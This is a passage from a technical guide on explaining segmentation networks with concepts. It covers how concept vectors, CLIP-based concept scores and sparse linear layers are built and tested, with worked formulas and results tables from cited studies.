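| Concept | Botanical garden | Field | Machinery | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | +4.2 | +18.0 | −37.9 | −10.9 |
| Car | +1.8 | +10.9 | −27.5 | −6.8 |
| Cow | +1.3 | +8.8 | −17.9 | +0.2 |
| Potted plant | −16.5 | +0.8 | −10.7 | +2.4 |
| Cat | −2.5 | −1.9 | −0.3 | +2.1 |

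Some of these changes have nothing to do with bias. The IoU falls for nearly every concept in front of machinery, probably because the scene is cluttered, and a potted plant is hard to pick out in a garden. Better evidence of bias comes from backgrounds that raise the IoU for one concept and lower it for another. Indoor rooms, for example, raised it by 8.4% for cats and lowered it by 19.1% for cows.

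Schwalbe and colleagues' results only weakly support the safety risk they emphasize most, that probes find wild animals less well on roads. On roads, the IoU changed by +0.2% for cows, −0.1% for horses and −2.2% for elephants. It fell more for objects that belong on streets, such as cars (−6.8%) and street signs (−9.7%), and the researchers could not fully explain these larger losses. All these percentages are relative, so a 10% loss takes an average IoU of 0.45 to about 0.41.

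The remedy is to train the probe on images with pasted backgrounds as well as the original photographs. Probes trained this way did better on new backgrounds and lost little or no performance on the original photographs. One pasted version of each image was enough. Retraining also distinguishes between two possible causes of the weakness. If the weakness disappears, it came from the images the analyst collected for the concept, but if it remains, the network's own features probably depend on the background.

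### Concept vectors from example images

Masks take a lot of work to make, and TCAV, the method of *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, doesn't need them. The analyst collects a set of images that show the concept (about 30 from a search engine can be enough) and a set of random images. The network turns each image into a feature map, which the analyst flattens into a single list of numbers. The analyst then trains a linear classifier on these lists to separate the two sets. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images.

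An even simpler recipe is to subtract the average features of the random images from the average features of the concept images:

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Either vector applies to a whole image, and a flattened one has a separate weight for each feature at each position. "Stripes on the left" and "stripes on the right" are then different patterns. To get a concept map, it's better to give each feature channel a single weight that holds everywhere. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues do this by adding up each channel over the H × W positions before they train the classifier. The score for the whole image then splits exactly into one share per position:

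$$b + \sum_{c}\alpha_c \sum_{p} z_c(p) \;=\; \sum_p \Big[\frac{b}{HW} + \sum_c \alpha_c\, z_c(p)\Big]$$

In this formula, $z_c(p)$ is the value of channel c at position p, $\alpha_c$ is the channel's weight and b is the classifier's constant. The bracketed term on the right is the concept score at p. This method needs no masks for training, but the classifier only had to decide whether the concept was somewhere in the picture, so the locations on the map are a by-product.

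### Probes that separate the examples for the wrong reason

Analysts usually judge a concept vector by how well its classifier separates new images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that this test is weak. For each of their 148 concepts, they trained a classifier on features from ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using 50 images that contained the concept and 50 that did not. All 148 classifiers separated their training images perfectly, because each image had far more feature values than there were training images. The classifiers averaged 81% accuracy on new images.

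They then made a deliberately bad probe for each concept. For "horse", they ran the first classifier on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly accepted 50 of them. They trained a second classifier to separate those 50 pictures from other pictures without horses, so none of its training pictures contained a horse. Across all the concepts, these second classifiers still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy. Their vectors also resembled the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

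Part of that resemblance is expected, because the first classifier picked the training images for the second. The mistakes may also have shared real features with the concept. For example, a cow mistaken for a horse has legs and fur like a horse, as well as a meadow behind it. The experiment shows that an accuracy of around 80% is no evidence against the original vectors consisting mostly of background, though it doesn't prove that they do.

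Two stricter tests deal with the background directly. One repeats the accuracy test after replacing the backgrounds with random scenes. The other measures the share of positive scores in the concept map that falls inside the true mask. The table gives both results for several kinds of vector. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Kind of vector | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Share of score inside the mask |
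|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, separate weights at each position | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Classifier, one weight per channel | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Difference of averages, one weight per channel | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| Trained on masks, one weight per channel | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |
| Mean of classifier and mask-trained vectors, one weight per channel | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 |

The vector with the lowest accuracy on original images held up best on new backgrounds, so an analyst choosing by ordinary accuracy would have rejected it. Still, 0.607 is poor, though pasted images look unnatural and some of the drop may come from the network's features rather than the vectors. The last column is also hard to judge alone, because a map spread evenly over the image would score the share of the image that the object covers.

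The maps showed that the classifier vector for "car" responded to wheels and stretches of road, while the mask-trained vector responded to shiny metal. For "building", the classifier vector often lit up the upper corner of the picture, perhaps as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. This happened much less with one weight per channel. Training with masks keeps a vector on the object but, as with "car", may tie it to a texture that other objects share.

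### How much a concept vector varies

Even a set of random images yields a vector if it is labelled as a concept, so *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* recommends repeating the fit, typically 500 times, each time comparing the concept images with new random images. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) derives how much the vector should change between repeats. If the concept images stay fixed and the number N of random images grows, the total variance of the vector's components falls in proportion to 1/N under mild conditions.

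For the difference of averages the reason is short. The average of the concept images doesn't change, so all the variation comes from the average of N random images, and the variance of an average is the variance of a single image divided by N:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

The numerator is the variance of the random images' features, summed over all features. Doubling the number of random images therefore halves the vector's variance. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this pattern by fitting 50 vectors at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, and repeating the experiment ten times. The pattern held for image classifiers, models of text and tables, and vision-language models, but they did not test segmentation networks. They advise analysts who need a stable vector to use the difference of averages with as many random images as is practical, because this method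 is about 46 times faster than logistic regression and at least as stable for the same computing time. TCAV's own sensitivity score can stay unstable even after the vector has become stable.

A stable vector can still be wrong. In the table above, the difference of averages did worst on new backgrounds, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that more training images did not improve its accuracy. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one without grass barely changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. An analyst who follows only the advice on stability may therefore get a precise vector that combines horses with grass.

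The 1/N rule leaves out three other sources of variation. The first is the choice of concept images. Earlier work cited by Wenkmann and Garreau found that vectors for the same concept can point in quite different directions when they are learned from different datasets. The second is the choice of images without the concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues found in *Explaining Explainability* (2024) that this choice can substantially change what a vector means in a skin cancer classifier. If these images are everyday photographs, a vector for "irregular border" could just separate skin from everything else, so the images should show other skin lesions. The third is the layer. Nicolson and colleagues show that vectors for the same concept in two layers don't have equivalent effects on the network, and they recommend fitting vectors in several layers.

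They also describe entangled vectors, which respond to a second concept as well as the one they are named after. If most striped objects in the examples are red, the vector for "striped" will give red objects higher scores even when they have no stripes.

### A separate part segmenter

An analyst with many part masks can train a second segmentation network on them and use its output as concept maps. Greybox XAI did this with architectural features. The maps can be much sharper than a probe's because the second network has its own decoder. If concepts overlap, as "striped" and "wheel" might, the network needs an independent yes-or-no output for each concept, because a softmax treats them as mutually exclusive.

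The usual test of a part segmenter is its IoU for each part on held-out images. An average over all parts can hide failure on a rare one. Like a probe, a part segmenter is trained and can rely on backgrounds and other shortcuts, so it needs the same pasting test. For example, a segmenter that marks a kerb wherever asphalt meets something pale will draw neat outlines where there are no kerbs.

If the network under study confuses kerbs with lane markings, the part maps will still distinguish the two, and a surrogate fitted to those maps can reflect the confusion only in its weights. One advantage of this separation is that the concept scores cannot inherit the mistakes of the network they are supposed to explain.

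### Scores from a vision-language model

CLIP can score concepts without concept labels. It turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers of equal length, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. Anyone can add a concept to the vocabulary by typing a word. But the score depends on everything in the image associated with that word, including things that only suggest the concept.

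Kazmierczak and colleagues measured this with sets of three image groups. The first group shows a class with a certain part visible, the second shows the same class with that part out of view, and the third shows another class that never has the part. For example, the score for "tail" should be high only for foxes whose tails are visible. They repeated each comparison ten times with randomly drawn images. The table gives the average CLIP scores on façades (MonuMAI), birds (CUB) and everyday objects (ImageNet). The failure rate is how often the group without the part scored higher than the group with it.

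| Dataset | Part in view | Same class, part out of view | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonuMAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The scores separate the classes but hardly depend on whether the part is visible, and on birds the comparison came out near chance. One flaw in the design is that pictures in which a part is out of view are more often close-ups, which Kazmierczak and colleagues note may raise their scores. Some of the failures could therefore reflect framing. Either way, the result is a problem for a linear layer, because a "tail" score that really detects foxes will predict the label "fox" very well.

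Their remedy, CHILI, breaks the score down by location. CLIP's image model divides the picture into patches and combines them through many attention heads, which are components that each gather information from selected patches. The score is approximately a sum over patches i, heads h and layers l:

$$S = \sum_{l,h,i} A_{i,l,h} + \varepsilon$$

The remainder ε collects the contributions that don't pass through the heads. Summing A over heads and layers gives one number per patch, which is already a concept map. CHILI then compares each head's map with the concepts' true masks and gives the head a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with their IoU. The weighted maps form the "object" part of the score, and the rest forms the "context" part. The explanation uses only the object part.

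CHILI improves the scores slightly. The researchers measured how often a picture with the part outranks a picture of the same class without it, where guessing gives 0.5. With CHILI, this rate rose from 0.550 to 0.587 on façades, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on birds. The average IoU of the part maps on ImageNet rose from 46.2% to 47.7%. CHILI also needs masks to set its weights, and an analyst who has masks could instead train a probe on the network itself.

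### Teaching CLIP's concepts to the network's features

Two methods join CLIP's open vocabulary to the features of another network. The earlier is Text2Concept, by Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023). It fits a linear map from the network's features f(x) to CLIP's features g(x) for the same images, without any labels:

$$\min_{A,d}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A f(x) + d - g(x)\rVert^2$$

The analyst can then compare the translated features with t, CLIP's vector for any phrase. The dot product t · (Af(x) + d) equals (Aᵀt) · f(x) plus a constant, so Aᵀt is a concept vector in the network's own feature space, made from a phrase instead of example images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues write that concept vectors can often be mapped linearly from one model to another. Text2Concept was built for whole images and gives one score per image rather than a map.

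SALF-CBM, the method of Benou and Riklin Raviv, produces maps. It relies on an odd habit of CLIP: a red circle drawn on a picture shifts the score towards whatever is inside the circle, while the rest of the picture still counts as context. The method has four steps:

1. Make 49 copies of each training image, each with a red circle at a different point of a 7 × 7 grid.
2. Compute CLIP's score for every concept and every copy, which gives a 7 × 7 target map per concept.
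3. Resize the network's feature map to the same grid and fit one vector per concept, the same at every position, so that its scores follow CLIP's.
4. For a new image, apply only these vectors. CLIP is no longer needed.

The vectors have the same form as Net2Vec's, apart from the constant and the squeezing function, but they are fitted to CLIP's scores instead of human masks. For each concept and grid position, the fit compares the vector's scores with CLIP's across all training images, after centring both sets and cubing the values so that strong matches count most. The fit depends only on the pattern across images, so each concept has its own arbitrary scale, and an analyst has to standardise the scores before comparing concepts.

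Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with an outline of the main object. The maps' average IoU was 58.3%, compared with 55.8% for the best of six heat-map methods and 53.3% for Grad-CAM. One heat-map method had a higher mean average precision, 88.4% against 85.3%. For this test they replaced the vocabulary with the phrase "An image of a" followed by each class name, so the result applies to whole objects and not to parts such as wheels or beaks.

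In a user study of SALF-CBM, 25 people looked at the five images that scored highest for a concept and rated whether the concept's name described something the images shared. SALF-CBM's concepts got clearly better ratings than individual units of an ordinary network. But the participants judged whole images, so a concept could pass this test even if its map highlighted the wrong place.

Classification accuracy doesn't show how good the maps are. On birds, it was 73.6% with a 5 × 5 grid, 74.4% with 7 × 7 and 74.1% with 9 × 9, so it barely depends on how finely the map divides the picture. The grid matters more for a segmentation network. On a street photograph 2,048 pixels wide, seven grid points are roughly 300 pixels apart, which is much wider than most lane markings.

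One example shows how hard it can be to trace an error. The model labelled a traffic light as a parking meter, and the concept maps showed mostly sign-related concepts at the traffic lights. The network's features may not have distinguished lights from signs, or CLIP may have scored traffic lights as signs in the training images and the fitted maps reproduced that mistake. To find out which, the analyst has to compare CLIP's target maps with true outlines, and then compare the fitted maps with CLIP's.

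### Checks before fitting the layer

Researchers have not agreed on a minimum acceptable concept score, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no standard test for a misaligned vector existed. The published numbers come from other kinds of model, so the checks below use the images and the layer of the segmentation network under study.

1. **Location.** Outline each concept by hand in some images that played no part in the training, and compute the IoU of its map. Then do the same for a fixed map that marks the concept's usual position in every image. A "lane marking" map has to beat the fixed map before it counts as more than a position detector.
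2. **Presence within a class.** Compare stretches of road that have lane markings with stretches that have none. If the scores can't tell them apart, they follow the class and not the concept.
3. **Background.** Paste the concept onto other scenes and compute the IoU again. If a probe does worse, retrain it with pasted backgrounds and note what remains.
4. **Repeats.** Refit the vector with new random images, then with new concept images, and compare the resulting maps as well as the vectors. CLIP has nothing to refit, but its score also depends on the wording, so try "kerb", "curb" and "edge of the pavement".
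5. **A false concept.** Train a probe on the first probe's mistakes, as in the horse experiment. If it detects the real concept almost as well, the accuracy of the first probe means little.
6. **Overlap.** Compute how strongly the maps of different concepts agree. "Wheel" and "car" should agree to some extent, but "wheel" and "sky" should not. Merge concepts whose maps nearly coincide.
7. **Inspection.** Look at regions with high, middling and low scores, since the top few can flatter a vector. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, sorting pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO" put pinstripes first, which revealed what the example photographs had in common.

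A concept that fails should be removed from the vocabulary or renamed to match what its map marks. For example, if the "car" map marks shiny metal, its weight should be labeled "shiny metal."

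## Fitting the linear layer to pixels or regions

After checking the concept maps, the analyst has a table of scores with one row for each position and one column for each concept. Ordinary software for logistic regression can fit the linear layer to this table, in six steps:

1. Choose what a row stands for: a pixel, a patch (one cell of the feature map's grid) or a region.
2. Divide the images into training, validation and test sets, keeping all the rows of an image together.
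3. Put the concept scores on a common scale.
4. Choose the target and the loss.
5. Give rare classes more weight.
6. Add a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and choose its strength on the validation images.

### Units and splits

A network that shrinks a street photograph of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels by a factor of 16 in each dimension produces a feature map of 64 × 128 = 8,192 cells, each covering a patch of 256 pixels. Enlarging the concept maps to full resolution before the fit gives 256 times as many rows but no new information about the concepts, so patches are the natural unit for scores from a probe. In a surrogate, the target for a patch is the average of the network's probabilities over its pixels. Single pixels make sense when the concept maps are sharp, as those from a separate part segmenter can be. Whole images are too coarse because concepts that appear in the same pictures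 can look related even though they occupy different places, and *CFM* gives the example of "field" and "cow".

Regions are easier to read than patches because a street scene may have 30 regions but 8,192 patches. The analyst averages each concept's scores and the target over each region. But each region gets only one label, so a region that covers both road and pavement will always be partly wrong. To find the most pixels on which any region-based layer can agree with the network, the analyst can give each region the network's most common label inside it and count the pixels where that label matches the network's mask.

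The analyst has to split the data into training and test sets by image because neighbouring patches have nearly the same scores and usually the same label. If the analyst holds out a random fifth of all patches, almost every test patch has neighbours in the training set, and the test only measures how well the layer describes photographs it was fitted to. Frames from one drive, or scans of one patient, also belong in the same set.

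Fifty photographs of this size give 409,600 rows, but from only 50 scenes. Survey statisticians correct for such grouping by dividing the number of rows by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rows per group and ρ is the correlation between rows in the same group. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 409,600 rows are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. Sampling just 200 patches per photograph would still give the equivalent of about 900. The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide for weights, but it suggests that adding images helps more than sampling more patches from each image.

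### Scaling the scores

The penalty in step 6 depends on the size of the weights, which depends on the scale of the scores. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) write in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* that CLIP scores for a concept may range only from 0.1 to 0.3 within a dataset. Such a concept needs five times the weight of a concept whose scores range from 0 to 1 to have the same effect, so it would incur a larger penalty.

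Bénard and colleagues rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 on the training images. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) instead standardise each score as $z_j = (c_j - \mu_j)/s_j$, where $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are its mean and standard deviation on the training set. This seems safer for pixels, since a single outlying pixel can set an end of a 0-to-1 scale. Standardising also makes the bias equal to the class's logit where every concept has its average score. A missing lane marking can now lower the road logit, because its standardised score is negative.

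### The objective

Srivastava and colleagues fitted the linear layer of an image classifier by minimising cross-entropy plus an elastic-net penalty. With class weights added, and with probabilities allowed as targets, the objective is

$$\min_{W,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\omega_k\, q_{ik}\log p_{ik} \;+\; \lambda\Big[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert_1\Big]$$

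$$p_{ik}=\frac{\exp(w_k\cdot z_i+b_k)}{\sum_m \exp(w_m\cdot z_i+b_m)}$$

Here $z_i$ holds the scaled scores of row i, $p_{ik}$ is the probability the layer gives class k, and $q_{ik}$ is the target. For a replacement, $q_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a surrogate, the network's probabilities are a better target than its labels, because the label can be the same whether the network gives road a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. With probabilities as targets and no class weights, minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the layer's output from the network's, since the cross-entropy and the divergence differ only by a term that doesn't contain W or b.

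A surrogate can also be fitted with squared error on the logits. The analyst should first subtract the mean logit at each position, because adding a constant to all the logits there doesn't change the softmax output. Otherwise the layer would be fitted partly to an offset that doesn't affect the mask.

The factor $\omega_k$ is the weight of class k. If tumour covers 1% of the pixels, a layer that never predicts tumour is right on 99% of them. Weights of 99 for tumour and 1 for background make the two classes count equally, but they also raise the tumour logit relative to background by about ln 99, or 4.6. The layer then describes the network poorly, giving tumour a probability of about 0.92 where the network gives 0.1. Subtracting $\ln\omega_k$ from each bias after the fit removes most of this distortion, and all of it if the layer can match the network's probabilities exactly.

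The second term is the penalty. $\lVert W\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, $\lVert W\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of their squares, λ sets the overall strength, and α sets the balance between the two. The absolute-value part pushes small weights toward zero as hard as large ones, so a concept that improves the fit too little ends up with a weight of exactly zero. The squared part mainly restrains large weights and tends to share weight among concepts that occur together. Bénard and colleagues set α to 0.99, so their penalty works almost entirely by selecting concepts. The penalty does not apply to the biases.

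### How many concepts to keep

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes how to choose λ for an image classifier. The software fits a layer at each of a series of decreasing λ values. The first layer's weights are all zero, and the last layer is dense. The analyst then picks a layer by its sparsity or its accuracy on validation images.

Srivastava and colleagues measure sparsity by the average number of non-zero weights per class, which they call the number of effective concepts. Bénard and colleagues report that Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc replacement had about 500 non-zero weights for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or about 50 per class. Few readers could follow a decision with 50 terms, and Srivastava and colleagues recommend about five per class.

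They also give a mathematical reason for a low number. Suppose each position has d features and the analyst replaces the concept vectors with k random directions. For any linear classifier on the features, with weights w, a linear layer on the k random scores can approximate it with an average squared error of at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{for } k<d, \qquad 0 \quad\text{for } k\ge d$$

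where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 512 meaningless "concepts" are enough for a perfect copy. A long vocabulary will therefore fit well whatever its words are, and only a short list of non-zero weights puts the words to any test.

However, using too few concepts ruins the fit. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) limited a bird classifier to about five active concepts, and its accuracy fell close to chance. That limit covered all 200 species together, so it was much harsher than five concepts per species. With five per species, a linear layer in Bénard and colleagues' experiments still reached 44% accuracy. For a segmentation network, the analyst should also count concepts per class, since "sky" may need one and "pavement" six.

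### Enlarging the maps

A layer that works on patches has to produce a mask at full size. Bilinear upsampling computes the value at pixel p as a weighted average of the four nearest cells r, with coefficients $a_r(p)$ that depend only on position and add up to one. It therefore makes no difference whether the analyst enlarges the scores or the logits:

$$\sum_j w_{kj}\sum_r a_r(p)\,c_j(r)+b_k \;=\; \sum_r a_r(p)\Big[\sum_j w_{kj}\,c_j(r)+b_k\Big]$$

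The same holds for each concept's contribution. If "lane marking" scores 0.8 in one cell and 0.2 in the next, a pixel halfway between them gets 0.5. With a weight of 2.5, the contributions are 2.0 and 0.5 in the two cells and 1.25 at the pixel, which is both their average and 2.5 × 0.5. Averaging over a region is also linear, so a region's mean logit splits into contributions too. But the squeezing function in a Net2Vec probe is not linear, so the analyst has to apply it before enlarging the map, both during fitting and afterwards.

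The concepts' contributions no longer add up after softmax. In the earlier example with two classes, the pixel's logits were 1.9 for road and −0.2 for pavement, which gives road a probability of 0.89. Setting the lane-marking score to zero lowers that probability by 0.64, and setting the kerb score to zero raises it by 0.06. These changes sum to a drop of 0.58, but setting both scores to zero lowers the probability by only 0.44. Contributions to the difference between the two logits do add up: 3.2 from lane marking, −0.9 from kerb and −0.2 from the biases make 2.1.

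Taking the class with the highest logit loses even more. In this example the lane-marking score could drop from 0.8 to 0.28 without changing the label. Interpolating the logits before choosing the class can also give a pixel a label that neither neighbouring cell has. If one cell has logits of 3, 2 and 0 for road, pavement and grass, and the next has 0, 2 and 3, the logits halfway between them are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the pixel there is labelled pavement. A reviewer who sees a thin strip of an unexpected class along a border should check for this before looking for a cause in the concepts.

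### When the fit comes for free

Many segmentation networks end in a linear layer, a 1×1 convolution. If the analyst gets the concept scores from linear probes on the features just before this layer, the network's last step and the explanation are both linear in the same features. With enough concept vectors, the explanation will then reproduce the network's logits exactly. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of recent image classifiers, arguing that a linear map from features to concepts followed by another from concepts to classes is a single linear map, so the concepts in the middle are mathematically redundant.

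Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, make use of this freedom on segmentation networks. They multiply the features X before the last convolution by an orthogonal matrix M, which rotates them, and multiply the weights W by the same matrix:

$$(XM)(WM)^{\top} = X M M^{\top} W^{\top} = X W^{\top}$$

They train M so that each rotated channel is active in a compact spot, and explain the channel with patches from training images instead of a name. The rotation doesn't change the logits, so the mean IoU of their DeepLabV3 network stayed at 85.70%. Two networks with prototypes built in from the start reached about 72%, against 77.7% for the ordinary network they were based on. But each rotation splits the same logits into different contributions, so we can't tell from an exact fit whether a split is the right one.

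*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the linear concept map with a small two-layer network, which prevents the two maps from merging. When used to explain an existing network, however, a more powerful scorer can find concepts that the network itself never separated, a drawback Schwalbe and colleagues pointed out for probes. Scoring the concepts at an earlier layer prevents the merging without a stronger probe, because the network's remaining layers are nonlinear.

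### Context from other positions

At pixel p, the layer uses only the scores at p. The features there already contain information from the surroundings, so context does reach the layer, but it is attributed to a local concept. In the photograph from Dreyer and colleagues, the segmentation of a horse depended partly on a hurdle. The hurdle's score is roughly zero on the horse's back, so its contribution there is also roughly zero, however much the network relied on it.

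The simplest remedy is to give each concept a second column, holding its average score in a window around the pixel:

$$\mathrm{logit}_k(p)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,c_j(p)+\sum_j u_{kj}\,\bar c_j(p)+b_k$$

Here $\bar c_j(p)$ is the average and $u_{kj}$ is its weight. The layer stays linear, and a reader can tell "hurdle here" from "hurdle nearby", but can't tell where the nearby hurdle is.

Bénard and colleagues used a similar method to explain an object detector for overhead images. They took two crops of every detected object, one tight and one ten times as wide and as high, and scored object concepts on the tight crop and background concepts on the wide one. For one car only a few pixels across, the main evidence for "vehicle" was the surrounding road and "white blurry shape on darker background". The tight crop alone would not have shown that the detector's logit varied with the scene as well as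 the object.

### Weighing regions: SEG-MIL-CBM

Eisenberg and colleagues combine evidence from several regions in a model called SEG-MIL-CBM. It is an image classifier, not a segmentation network. CLIP picks concepts that suit the image, a detector draws boxes around them, and a general-purpose segmenter turns the boxes into regions. A trained network computes features for each region, and a linear map turns them into concept scores $z_{i,j}$. The logit of class k is a weighted average over the regions i:

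$$\ell_k=\sum_i a_{i,k}\Big(\sum_j w_{kj}\,z_{i,j}+b_k\Big),\qquad \sum_i a_{i,k}=1$$

Concept j in region i contributes $a_{i,k}\,w_{kj}\,z_{i,j}$ to class k, where the attention weight $a_{i,k}$ is how much region i counts for that class. This formula omits an optional factor for the size of the region.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested whether SEG-MIL-CBM relies on backgrounds using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. Most birds in the training set appear on their natural background, and the test measures accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst. SEG-MIL-CBM reached 72.0%, compared with 65.1% for their own version of SALF-CBM and 60.0% for an ordinary network. Training methods designed for this problem, which don't use concepts, reached up to 92.9%. The table shows results on the same dataset when they changed one component at a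 time, using a different backbone from the one that reached 72.0%.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 85.4 | 71.3 |
| Attention computed from concept scores | 85.4 | 72.2 |
| No training signal to match CLIP's concept scores | 85.3 | 72.0 |
| All regions weighted equally | 82.1 | 66.5 |
| One region covering the whole image | 85.1 | 68.7 |

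Attention helps, but in the full model it comes from unnamed features, so a reader can see that a region mattered a lot but not why. Computing attention from the concept scores fixes this without lowering accuracy. The third row is a reason for caution, because the model did equally well when nothing tied its concepts to their names. In the main test of faithfulness, on ordinary bird photographs, ranking regions by attention alone predicted the effect of deleting them as well as ranking them by their full contributions did.

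Some of the benefit may come from removing the background. On 1,000 test images, Eisenberg and colleagues merged all the regions into one picture and blanked out the rest. Worst-group accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 70.5% for the separate regions with attention.

In segmentation, every region has its own label, so a region layer doesn't need attention. An analyst who wants context could let each region attend to the others, but none of these studies tested that on masks.

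### Interactions and curves: Hoeffding concept bottleneck models

Suppose a skin-lesion network gives melanoma a logit of 4 where a dark patch and an irregular border occur together, and 0 everywhere else. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit by squared error has a weight of 2 for each concept and a bias of −1. Its logits are 3 for both concepts, 1 for either alone and −1 for neither. In this fit, a dark patch adds 2 to the logit even where the border is smooth, although it has no effect on the network's logit there. With a cut-off of 2, the layer would still give all four cases the same labels as the network, so counting matching labels would not reveal the error.

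Adding the product of the two scores as a new column solves this case. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos, Fong and colleagues, 2020) presents a different approach for rating the beauty of landscapes. Its model gathers attributes into small groups whose effect on the rating depends on the context.

The Hoeffding concept bottleneck models of Bénard and colleagues allow for interactions too, but their results come from something else. The method fits boosted decision trees, which are sums of many small trees, to the concept scores. It then splits the result into one curve per concept, plus terms for pairs of concepts, and keeps the terms that explain most of the variation in the logit. With budgets of 3 to 10 terms per class, the pair terms never made the cut, and allowing them did not change the accuracy. The gains over a linear layer therefore come from the curves:

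$$\mathrm{logit}_k=b_k+\sum_j f_{kj}(c_j)$$

A typical curve is flat at low scores, rises steeply at some threshold, and is flat again at high scores. This fits the idea that a concept is either present or absent, a pattern that a straight line describes badly.

The test closest to explaining a segmentation network used crops from the overhead-image detector, with its logits as the target. The table compares linear layers and curves by the share of each logit's variance they explain and by how often they give the detector's label, with every class weighted equally.

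| Measure | Linear, 3 terms per class | Curves, 3 terms | Linear, 5 terms | Curves, 5 terms | Linear, 10 terms | Curves, 10 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, vehicle logit | 27% | 68% | 41% | 76% | 64% | 80% |
| Variance explained, aircraft logit | 41% | 67% | 52% | 72% | 66% | 76% |
| Variance explained, boat logit | 21% | 63% | 40% | 65% | 61% | 73% |
| Agreement on labels | 48% | 88% | 67% | 90% | 88% | 93% |

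The linear layer needed ten concepts to do as well on labels as curves did with three. These surrogates explain how the detector classifies an object but not how it locates one. A segmentation network classifies and locates objects at the same time.

Curves also avoid one way of choosing the wrong concept. In a simulation by Bénard and colleagues, a logit depends only on concept A, and it stays at zero until A reaches 0.5, then rises. Concept B has no effect on the logit but falls from 1 to 0 as A rises from 0 to 0.5. A straight line in A explains 80% of the variance, and adding B raises this to 94% because B helps fit the bend that a straight line misses. The linear layer therefore gives B a substantial weight, while the curve for B is almost flat. A similar effect may explain why their linear layer for satellite images counted "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for "Sea & Lake".

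Straight lines did better than curves on the bird dataset, which has about 30 training images per species. With five concepts per species, the linear layer reached 44.1% and the curves 40.4%. Straight lines may also work better for an analyst who has thousands of patches from only 50 photographs. Because a curve is not linear, its contributions remain valid after upsampling only if the analyst computes them on the patches and then enlarges the results.

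### The cost in readability

The table counts what a reader would have to inspect for 50 concepts and 20 classes before any penalty removes terms.

| Layer | What it can express | What the reader inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Each concept's effect at its own position | 1,000 weights |
| With window averages | Concepts nearby | 2,000 weights |
| With attention over regions | Some regions counting more than others | 1,000 weights, and for each image one attention value per region and class |
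| With curves | Thresholds | 1,000 curves |
| With products of pairs | "A only when B" | 25,500 weights |

A penalty can cut any of these to five terms per class, but some terms are still harder to read than others. A weight can be stated in a sentence, whereas a curve needs a graph. If the layer includes a product of "dark patch" and a border concept, "dark patch" no longer has a single importance, because its effect depends on the border. It makes sense to fit the plain layer first, then add one kind of term at a time and keep it only if it reduces the error on held-out images by more than that error varies between different splits of the images.

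## Reading the weights

A concept's weight shows how much a class's logit rises when that concept's score rises by one unit and all other scores stay the same. What the concept adds at a particular pixel also depends on its score there. Consider an invented layer that decides between "road" and "pavement". With two classes, the probability of road depends only on the road logit minus the pavement logit, so one weight per concept is enough. At one pixel, the layer gives these values:

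| Concept | Score | Weight for road against pavement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Lane marking | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Kerb | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

The bias is −0.5, so the logit is 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives road a probability of about 0.82. Lane marking has the largest weight, but asphalt contributes most because its score is higher.

### From one pixel to a dataset

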